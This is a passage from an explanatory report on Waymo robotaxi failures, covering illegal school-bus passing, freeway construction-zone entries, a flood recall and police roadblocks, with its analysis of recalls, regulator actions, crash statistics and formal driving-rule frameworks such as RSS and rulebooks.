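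| When it applies | At all times | While the bus is picking up or dropping off students with its signal on |
| Who must stop | Traffic on the road it faces | Traffic from both directions, unless the two directions have separate roadways |
| When a driver may go | After stopping, once the junction is clear | When the bus moves off, its driver waves the car on, or the signal goes off |

Roadways count as separate if a physical barrier or a strip closed to traffic divides them, but not if only a left-turn lane does. Oncoming drivers on a wide street must therefore check what divides it to know whether they must stop for the bus. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, notes that every state requires drivers in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but that state laws differ for wider or divided roads.

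A driver who has stopped at a stop sign may drive on once the road is clear, but a driver who has stopped for a school bus must keep waiting even if the road is clear, because a child may be about to walk out from behind the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, told School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*) that the robotaxis treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all.

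### Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator in the car came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended at the front, where students cross. The car stopped, then turned right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front, near students who were getting off, and drove down the whole left side, past the stop arm.

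The car steered around the bus, so the software had evidently detected it. The software seems to have treated the bus as an obstacle to get past.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Cameras recorded many of these incidents in Austin, where the school district had fitted them to all 519 of its buses in 2024. On November 20, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo. Their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a robotaxi drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m.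 and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop operating at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend its service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The company said its latest software already handled these situations better than human drivers do.

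### Making way for a bus that was not leaving

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on December 10, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had updated the software in all of them between November 5 and November 17, so the recall formally recorded a fix that was already in place.

Waymo's explanation involves two parts of its software. One keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A robotaxi should move, for example, if it is in the way of a city bus trying to pull out. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed its prediction method in a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove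 on to make room.

If this is right, the cars recognised the school bus and began to yield to it, but between prediction and planning they lost the information that a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to move. The update changed the order of priorities so that staying stopped for a bus with active signals now ranks above making way.

Waymo says that a layer of its onboard software checks every proposed path against traffic laws. That layer should have rejected a path past an extended stop arm. Either it had no adequate rule for school buses or it was working from a wrong description of the scene. The recall report does not mention this layer.

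Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, rejects Waymo's account in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, arguing that it does not match the videos. He says that in many of them the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, and that the cars that did stop and then drive on were generally not moving aside to let the bus through. Hafezizadeh's remark that some cars never stopped supports the first point. The second point is weaker evidence against Waymo's account, because the software could misclassify the car as blocking a bus and clear the space by driving on.

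The dates also cast doubt on Waymo's explanation. A spokesperson for Atlanta's schools told Blad that the district had recorded nine violations since May 2025, but the software release that Waymo blames came out in late August. According to Waymo's report, its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some cars had been doing so before the increase. The August release may well have made an existing problem worse.

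The recall report also does not cover every violation known at the time. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 20. Some of the other violations may not have led to citations, or Waymo may have attributed them to other causes.

Machine learning may be the cause, because school buses are rare in driving data and different rules apply to the sign on a bus than to the sign on a post. Koopman suspects as much. In a second article, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he says he would expect this type of problem from end-to-end learning, whether or not it turns out to be the root cause here. Waymo has not said how its new prediction method works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars had learned a shortcut like those in the previous section or whether engineers had ranked two goals in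 the wrong order.

### Violations after the update

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that the software updates were in place. These five are poor evidence about whether the update worked, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17 and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

Later incidents are a fairer test. On December 1, a robotaxi passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's complaint, as reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. On December 19, another robotaxi drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 incidents in total.

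That is five more violations in about eight weeks, or roughly 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the real improvement was smaller. The figures are consistent with Waymo's statement that performance had improved materially, but the update had not solved the problem.

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a car park for a four-hour test with two robotaxis. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed. In a statement to an Austin television station, quoted by Koopman, Waymo described the work as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was also looking at whether its cars could tell when a bus's lights were on, a separate problem from the order of priorities it had blamed in the recall. The test would have been less useful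 for studying how the cars behave in a busy street, because a car park has no oncoming traffic or impatient drivers.

### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

On January 23, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation. The board investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Its most detailed public account of a school-bus incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one in Austin on the morning of January 12.

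At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and it had two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no divider, so oncoming traffic had to stop as well. A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching from the other direction in the left through lane. Events then went as follows:

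1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The stationary Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

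Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them had human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

The car was right to stop at first. It had detected what might be a school bus at work but could not confirm it. It still needed confirmation of whether the signals were on, and the agent's answer did not correctly provide it. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the "No" does not show which part the agent got wrong.

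The board has not said what the agent could see. Strobing lights are dark part of the time, so a poor or delayed picture might show them as off. That would not explain why the agent missed two extended stop arms. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and inferred that the bus was not loading.

It is also unclear whether those cars affected the Waymo. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its query, but the board's account gives only the order of events. A system that treated other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the rules would have been misled, because those drivers were all breaking the law.

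On East Oltorf Street, the car drove on after a person told it that the signals were not active. A new order of priorities would not have helped, so the fault that Waymo described in December does not explain this incident. At least two different failures can therefore lead to the same violation, and fixing one does not fix the other.

The NTSB called its information preliminary and said it was still determining the probable cause, so the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), was wrong. The board had not published a probable cause by September 2026. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

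### Asking a person for the missing context

On East Oltorf Street, the car's software flagged its uncertainty and sent a request for help, which is close to the best case for having a person supply missing context. The approach failed there because the software treated a single answer as final.

The driving system can reject an assistant's advice, and whether it should depends on how strong its own evidence is. Suppose the car estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1, when it asks an assistant, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. A "No" is 19 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it reduces the odds to 9 to 19, which still leaves about a 32% chance that the car is beside a loading school bus.

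If the car had started at 50%, the same answer would leave a 5% chance. These numbers are invented, and the board does not report the car's confidence level. But a car that has stopped for what looks like a school bus with its lights on has good reason to keep waiting after a single "No".

A car that waits unnecessarily also usually loses only a minute or so, because the bus will leave once it has finished loading, whereas a car that wrongly drives on may hit a child. Waymo could let an agent tell a car to stay stopped, but not to proceed while its cameras still show an extended stop arm. It could also require a second agent to agree, although two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. Texas law lists three events that allow a driver to proceed, and a remote agent's advice is not one of them.

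NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on December 3, 2025, almost six weeks before the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street. The agency asked what role remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the agent uses to decide that the car may go.

Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until its cars could handle them. The cars could avoid bus routes during school hours, use the district's bus-tracking app, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The last option would remove the need to judge the bus's signals, but a car might wait for hours at a bus parked for the day unless it had some other way to recognise that the bus was parked.

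### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that its cars drive more safely than people do. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and that none of the Austin events involved a collision. He said the company was confident its performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", and that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than people do.

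The pedestrian figure covers crashes, and passing a stopped bus seldom causes one, so a car can have an excellent crash record and still pass stopped buses more often than people do. The claim about buses could be true, since human drivers often pass them too. A national association of school transport directors estimates that drivers pass stopped buses illegally 42 million times a year, and five drivers illegally passed a single bus on East Oltorf Street. But Peña's statement included no rate for robotaxis or human drivers.

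Koopman's rough calculation, however, suggests that Waymo had a higher violation rate than human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. The school district had issued about 7,000 violations in an area of roughly 700,000 residents, or one for every 100 people.

But robotaxis drive much more than private cars. By NHTSA's figures, about 2,000 robotaxis drive two million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles each, whereas a private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. The gap would be wider if the 7,000 violations cover a full year, because Waymo's 24 occurred in less than five months.

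The rate at which cars pass stopped school buses should be calculated per bus encountered rather than per mile driven. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but that figure is not public. Without it, neither Waymo's claim nor Koopman's can be settled.

Koopman also cites an Austin school police official, who said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo got two dozen tickets. The comparison depends on whether the fleet counts as one driver or 200. If 24 violations fell at random on 200 cars, about 94% of the cars with a violation would have only one, close to the human figure. But the cars run the same software, so a correction by Waymo should change how all of them drive at once, while a ticket affects only the driver who gets it. It is therefore reasonable to expect more of the company after the first few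 tickets than of 200 separate drivers.

### The recall query of November 2026

The violations continued into the spring. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a March 25, 2026, incident to its investigation.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's recall update was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) describes the agency's filing, which covers 2,895 vehicles and states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update.

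The update may have had an effect even though most of the incidents happened after it. Only eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo linked to the fault and the end of the installation, while the period since then was almost a year, so even a much lower weekly rate could have produced more incidents.

NHTSA keeps the total confidential, along with the number that Waymo reported, and the public counts differ. The filing lists eight citations from Austin. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, although both districts had reported higher totals by January. Definitions may explain part of the difference, because NHTSA also asked in its December letter about cars that passed a bus just as its arm began to extend, which a school district might not count.

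The Austin school district's figures conflict with the majority NHTSA reported, since the district knew of 19 of its 24 violations by November 20. NHTSA's set therefore probably includes many incidents missing from the district's public count, either because they happened later or because only Waymo had recorded them.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is fair evidence of progress in Austin, where every bus has cameras, even though the schools were closed for the summer during that period. It is weaker evidence in cities where a citation depends on whether someone happens to film the car.

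The documents support two causes. Waymo reported a fault in the order of priorities, and the safety board reported in its preliminary account that a remote assistant gave one wrong answer. Neither cause explains why some cars never slowed down. Their software may have failed to detect the signals, or detected them and judged that they did not apply to the car's side of the road, and no public filing shows which.

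Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo later issued two recalls in late November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was because the vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second fault is related to the school bus failures because an officer's raised hand, like a stop arm, requires a driver to keep waiting after the road looks clear.

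## Robotaxis in freeway construction zones

A closed freeway lane usually has the same surface, markings and place on the map as an open one. Only the road crew's cones, signs and work vehicles show that it is closed. In 2026, Waymo reported about two dozen cases in which its robotaxis drove into closed freeway lanes, and issued two recalls as a result.

### How cones close a lane that the map shows as open

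A single cone in a lane may have fallen off a truck, and if so, a driver can steer around it. A slanting line of cones across a lane closes that lane. A straight line of cones along a lane marking closes the lane on one side and leaves the other open. To tell which side is closed, a driver looks at where the line began, where other traffic is going and where the work vehicles are. The meaning of the cones depends on their arrangement, but a cone detector would give the same output for each cone in all three scenes.

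Cones on a freeway usually stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them, so a system that checks only for free space would classify the gap as clear. The closed lane may also be emptier than the open one, which could make a planner designed to keep its distance from other vehicles more likely to choose it.

A map can make a construction zone harder for a robotaxi to handle. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* points out that a driverless car has to adjust when its map no longer matches the road. Google's patented method for stop signs treated a match with the map as evidence that a sign was permanent, but in a work zone the car has to give temporary objects priority over the map.

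Advance notice of lane closures can matter as much as better cameras. Suppose one freeway lane in 1,000 is closed at a given moment, and a car's cameras pick up a pattern that is 100 times as likely beside a closed lane as beside an open one. The odds that the lane is closed rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of only about 9%. If the car had started with a 50% chance of a closure there, based on a road authority's schedule, the same pattern would raise the probability to 99%.

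### Thirteen entries in April and May

In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, after more than a year of offering them to employees and their guests. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

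The first reported problems came five months later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, lists one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in Phoenix. In each, a car failed to recognise a ramp-closure sign and drove past it into a construction zone. The closures had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve its cars' awareness of closures. The filing does not specify whether those restrictions covered the Bay Area.

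On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. A passenger posted the next day that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The accompanying video is mostly audio, so it does little to confirm the details.

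Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and its safety board decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles in the fleet that could drive on freeways without a human.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Human drivers who meet a confusing closure each judge it separately, and most will probably get it right. Robotaxis with the same software may all misread the cones in the same way, so one misread closure can produce several entries in a night. But if someone notices the first entry quickly enough, Waymo can route the rest of the fleet around the closure, an option human drivers don't have.

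### Failing to see the zone, or giving it too little weight

Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them, or because they "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For Phoenix, the company mentions only the failure to recognise closure signs. For the seven Bay Area cars, it joins the two causes with "and/or", so the filing does not show how many of the cars had detected the construction zone and entered it anyway. Waymo used the same wording in the first version, which NHTSA received on June 17, and kept it when it amended the filing on July 2.

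The two causes need different repairs. Suppose a planner gives every possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest penalty. Staying in the open lane has a penalty of 5 because a truck ahead is braking. Entering the lane behind the cones has a penalty of *w* × *p*, where *p* is the software's estimated probability that the lane is closed and *w* is the weight the planner gives to entering a closed lane.

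| Fault | *w* | *p* | Cost of entering | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weight is too low | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | Enters the closed lane |
| The software barely recognises the zone | 20 | 0.20 | 4 | Enters the closed lane |
| None | 20 | 0.90 | 18 | Stays in the open lane |

The car enters the closed lane in both rows, so the two failures would look the same from outside. In the first row, *p* is already at its maximum of 1, so better recognition of the closure would not help. In the second row, the weight is high enough, but the software mostly fails to detect the cones.

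Waymo has not published how its planner weighs hazards, so these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an engineer cannot simply make *w* enormous. If a car is about to hit a stopped truck and the lane behind the cones is empty, swerving through the cones may be the right choice, but a planner with an enormous *w* would hit the truck instead.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 involved a similar fault. Waymo said its software had prioritized making way for a bus over staying stopped for it. In both cases, according to the company, a car could detect the important object and still give priority to something else.

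### Slowing for a flood without stopping

Waymo's recall over flooded roads gives a clearer example, because the company says the car detected the danger. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a section of a 40 mph road where the floodwater was too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable, and the car "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, describing the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable.

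Slowing down is a sensible first reaction to water of unknown depth, but the car then has to drive on if the water is shallow or stop if it is deep. Entering the water slowly is not the right response in either case. Stopping would not have required hard braking, since a car travelling at 40 mph and slowing at a gentle 2 m/s² stops in 80 metres.

Waymo did not explain why the defect affected only faster roads. Its planner may have treated stopping as more dangerous on those roads. The earlier freeway calculations showed that this would often be reasonable. If so, the flood was another hazard that the software recognised but gave too little weight.

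On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This first remedy did not change how the cars react to water. In a letter about the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

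The limits did not keep every car out of the water. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. SFist (2026) also attributes the suspension to cars that had driven into flooded areas. Such limits depend on a forecast, so a car must still be able to respond to flooding that was not predicted.

### The June update and the return to freeways

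Waymo installed its remedy for construction zones from June 16 to June 29. The update addressed both stated causes by improving the software's recognition of freeway construction zones and giving those zones higher priority relative to other hazards.

The update also made a car slow down when its software detected that it might already be in a construction zone. Slowing from 65 to 35 mph shortens a car's braking distance by 71%, so a worker who steps out is in much less danger, even if the software hasn't confirmed the construction zone. However, cars will sometimes slow down unnecessarily on open freeways.

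Waymo also made operational changes. One was meant to identify planned closures better, which would have been the most direct help in Phoenix. Another gave remote assistants more ability to help after a car had entered a construction zone. On a freeway, that help comes late because a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to look at the picture and answer, so the car has to slow down first.

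The filing includes no test results, so outsiders could not judge how well the new software worked before the cars returned to freeways. It lists June 25 as the date freeway operations began to resume, but press reports put the return about a month later. Holt (2026) reported it in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* on July 29, and Barmann wrote the next day that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. Both dates could be right if the cars drove without public passengers in the first month.

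### Three cars on Highway 101

The remedy either did not last or was never complete. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rivers, who summarises Waymo's second recall filing on the subject, counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The eight presumably include the three cars near Burlingame.

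That makes 11 entries in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18. Both periods begin and end with a known incident, which exaggerates the rates, and Waymo had a larger fleet in the autumn. The counts give little sign of a lasting improvement, though the update may have helped for a time, because Rivers mentions no entries between the update and October.

Waymo said of the new recall that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The June update was supposed to help with both problems by keeping cars out of closed lanes and slowing any car that might be in one. Waymo has not said publicly whether the same two causes were responsible again.

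### Overtaking a police roadblock

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back from something ahead. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked the shoulder too.

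A traffic break closes a whole freeway without cones or signs. Drivers can recognise it only from the behaviour of the police vehicles, and they have to understand that the police are driving slowly on purpose. A planner without that context may treat a patrol car at 30 mph like any other slow vehicle and classify the way around it as clear. This is a plausible reading of the video, but Waymo has not published a cause.

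According to Waymo, the June update improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the software detected no sign of construction on Interstate 280, the improvement might not have taken effect.

Waymo's other November recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, also involved an instruction given only through a person's actions. It followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and that the last signal still applied, but the account suggests that the robotaxi's software did not retain the instruction. Most of the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested remembered signs they could no longer see, so software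 can retain such information. An officer's signal is harder to store than a sign, because the officer may change it while out of sight. Waymo finished updating its fleet for this fault on November 6, before it filed the recall.

New California rules also let emergency officials supply context that robotaxis lack by sending a company an electronic request to keep its cars out of an area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the restriction lasts as long as the official specifies. A company that ignores it risks losing its permit.

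This should work well for a building fire that lasts for hours, because the cars no longer need to interpret hoses and hand signals. It suits a rolling roadblock much less, because the closed area moves with the police and a car at 65 mph covers about 2.2 miles in two minutes. An officer who is busy holding back traffic may also not have time to send a request.

### California's restriction and Waymo's national pause

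The DMV changed Waymo's permits for driverless service and testing on November 11, but the order became public only on November 17. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the company's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited repeated entries into zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. It added that the latest incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May 18 entries.

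To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This is stricter than requiring an update. In June, as far as the federal recall report shows, Waymo decided for itself when its remedy was good enough. Now the DMV will decide, and Potter reports that it has given no timetable.

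Waymo extended the pause to its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It continues to test on freeways with what it calls a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). These tests can expose the software to real closures with a human ready to take over. They could also produce the evidence the DMV wants, if Waymo records what the car would have done each time the specialist stepped in.

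The company filed its second closed-lane recall on November 19. By November 30, according to Rivers, it still had no software remedy and was instead keeping its driverless cars off freeways. This restriction removes the danger to freeway crews while it lasts, but how the same software handles cones on surface streets is still unclear. The cars still drive on those streets, though lower speeds make mistakes there less dangerous.

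### What a low crash rate shows about closed lanes

Waymo replied that the encounters on Highway 101 were "largely isolated incidents" and had caused no injuries or collisions. It also points to its overall record. Potter gives the company's figures as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles, over "rider-only" miles, which the cars drive without a human at the wheel.

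A comparison of this kind divides the fleet's crashes by its miles and compares the result with an estimated rate for human drivers. If people would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, a reduction of 82% means the fleet had 18. The human rate has to be estimated because nobody drove the same trips at the same times. The comparison is fair only if the estimate reflects similar roads, since freeways and city streets have different crash rates per mile. Differences in reporting also affect it, because people often don't report minor crashes, while a robotaxi company has cameras on every car and regulators who require reports. This is less of a problem for serious crashes, but those are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the percentage noticeably.

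Even with these limits, reductions of 82% and 95% are good evidence that Waymo's driving as a whole causes far fewer injuries than human driving would, because only very large errors in the benchmark could explain them. If the cars' failures in unusual scenes were already causing many serious crashes, the reductions would be smaller.

The average says very little about any one unusual scene. Let *f* be the share of human injury crashes that happen beside freeway closures. If the robotaxi's crash rate is *r*₁ times the human rate everywhere else and *r*₂ times the human rate beside closures, its overall rate compared with that of human drivers is

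(1 − *f*) × *r*₁ + *f* × *r*₂.

Suppose *f* is one in 10,000 and *r*₁ is 0.18. If the robotaxi were as good beside closures as elsewhere, the overall reduction would be 82%. If it were 50 times as dangerous as a human driver beside closures, the overall reduction would still be 81.5%. No published average is precise enough to reveal a difference that small. Similarly, the ten misleading stop signs in the 10,000 training clips had little effect on the average over all the clips.

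Waymo's freeway record is also short. Public freeway trips began in November 2025 and stopped twice within a year, and the company offered them in only five areas. Most of the miles in the fleet's average therefore probably come from surface streets, which also have closures but where traffic moves more slowly.

Whether the incidents were "isolated" depends on whether they are compared with all trips or only with the closures the cars encountered. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, so 11 entries amount to roughly one in 260,000 trips. But most trips never go near a closed freeway lane. If one trip in 1,000 did, the cars would have entered about one of every 260 closures they encountered, which would be a poor record where people are working on foot. Waymo has not published how many closures or school buses its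 cars encountered.

The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that these entries are safe. If each entry had the same independent chance of a collision, 11 entries without one would be compatible with a true chance of up to about 24%. The real chance may be far lower, since cars in these zones may have slowed down or met no workers. But entries on the same day at the same site are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 11 separate trials would. A single collision at freeway speed could kill several road workers, and the fleet's good record elsewhere does not protect them.

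## Writing context down as traffic rules

Waymo blamed wrong priorities for its school-bus violations and, at least partly, for its entries into construction zones, but nobody outside the company can inspect those priorities. Some researchers want developers to write such priorities down as rules, along with the facts that determine when each rule applies. A person could then read the rules, and a computer could check a planned path against them.

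### A minimum following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned five common-sense driving rules into mathematics, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Drivers should not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. They should also take care where they cannot see far, and avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes the camera system that Nassi and colleagues fooled with phantom signs.

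To avoid hitting someone from behind, a car needs a minimum gap. RSS calculates it for a bad but plausible case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* is the speed of the car in front.
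- *ρ* is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most that the car behind may accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it must brake afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest braking it assumes from the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 29 metres per second (65 mph), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 6 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The four terms are 14.5, 0.25, 75 and 52.6 metres. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a minimum gap of about 37 metres, or 1.3 seconds. If the car behind does not accelerate and both cars brake equally hard, the formula reduces to *vρ*. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, this gives 43.5 metres, the gap lost in the earlier freeway example.

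When the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind has *ρ* seconds to respond, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the same property for movement along the lane.

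The guarantee depends on the chosen values, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set. If *B* is too low, the proof fails whenever a driver brakes harder than *B*. If *B* is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In this example, that requires a gap of about 90 metres, which would disrupt normal traffic.

RSS does little about needless braking. The formula assumes the detected object is real, so if the software mistakes a shadow 60 metres ahead for a stationary car, the rule requires hard braking. The researchers treat such errors as a separate problem and propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. The following-distance rule also makes the car behind responsible for keeping a safe gap, so a car that stops for a billboard does not break the rule, even if another car then hits it from behind.

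### Ranking rules that conflict

A driver sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. A rulebook ranks the rules, and a lower-ranked rule matters only when the higher-ranked ones do not settle the choice.

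One of their examples has an obstacle in the car's lane and four possible paths. A score of 1 means the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Obstacle blocks it | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry on towards the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line and pass with room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross the line by more than necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |

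The rule against blocked paths ranks highest, and a preference for short paths ranks lowest. This eliminates path A and makes C better than D, because C is shorter. The choice between B and C depends on how the two middle rules, clearance and lane keeping, are ranked. If clearance ranks higher, the car crosses the line and takes path C; otherwise, it squeezes past on path B. When the obstacle is too wide for path B to exist, the car crosses the line under either ranking.

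A rule against collisions would rank above all of these, so the car would not cross the line into an oncoming vehicle. Apollo's planner, by contrast, treated its clearance margin as absolute and stopped in an empty lane. It would have driven on if it had ranked clearance below blockage.

Applying a strict ranking takes time, because the planner has to satisfy the top rule as well as it can before moving to the next. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses weights instead. Its planner sorts rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and multiplies the square of each violation by its tier's weight. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

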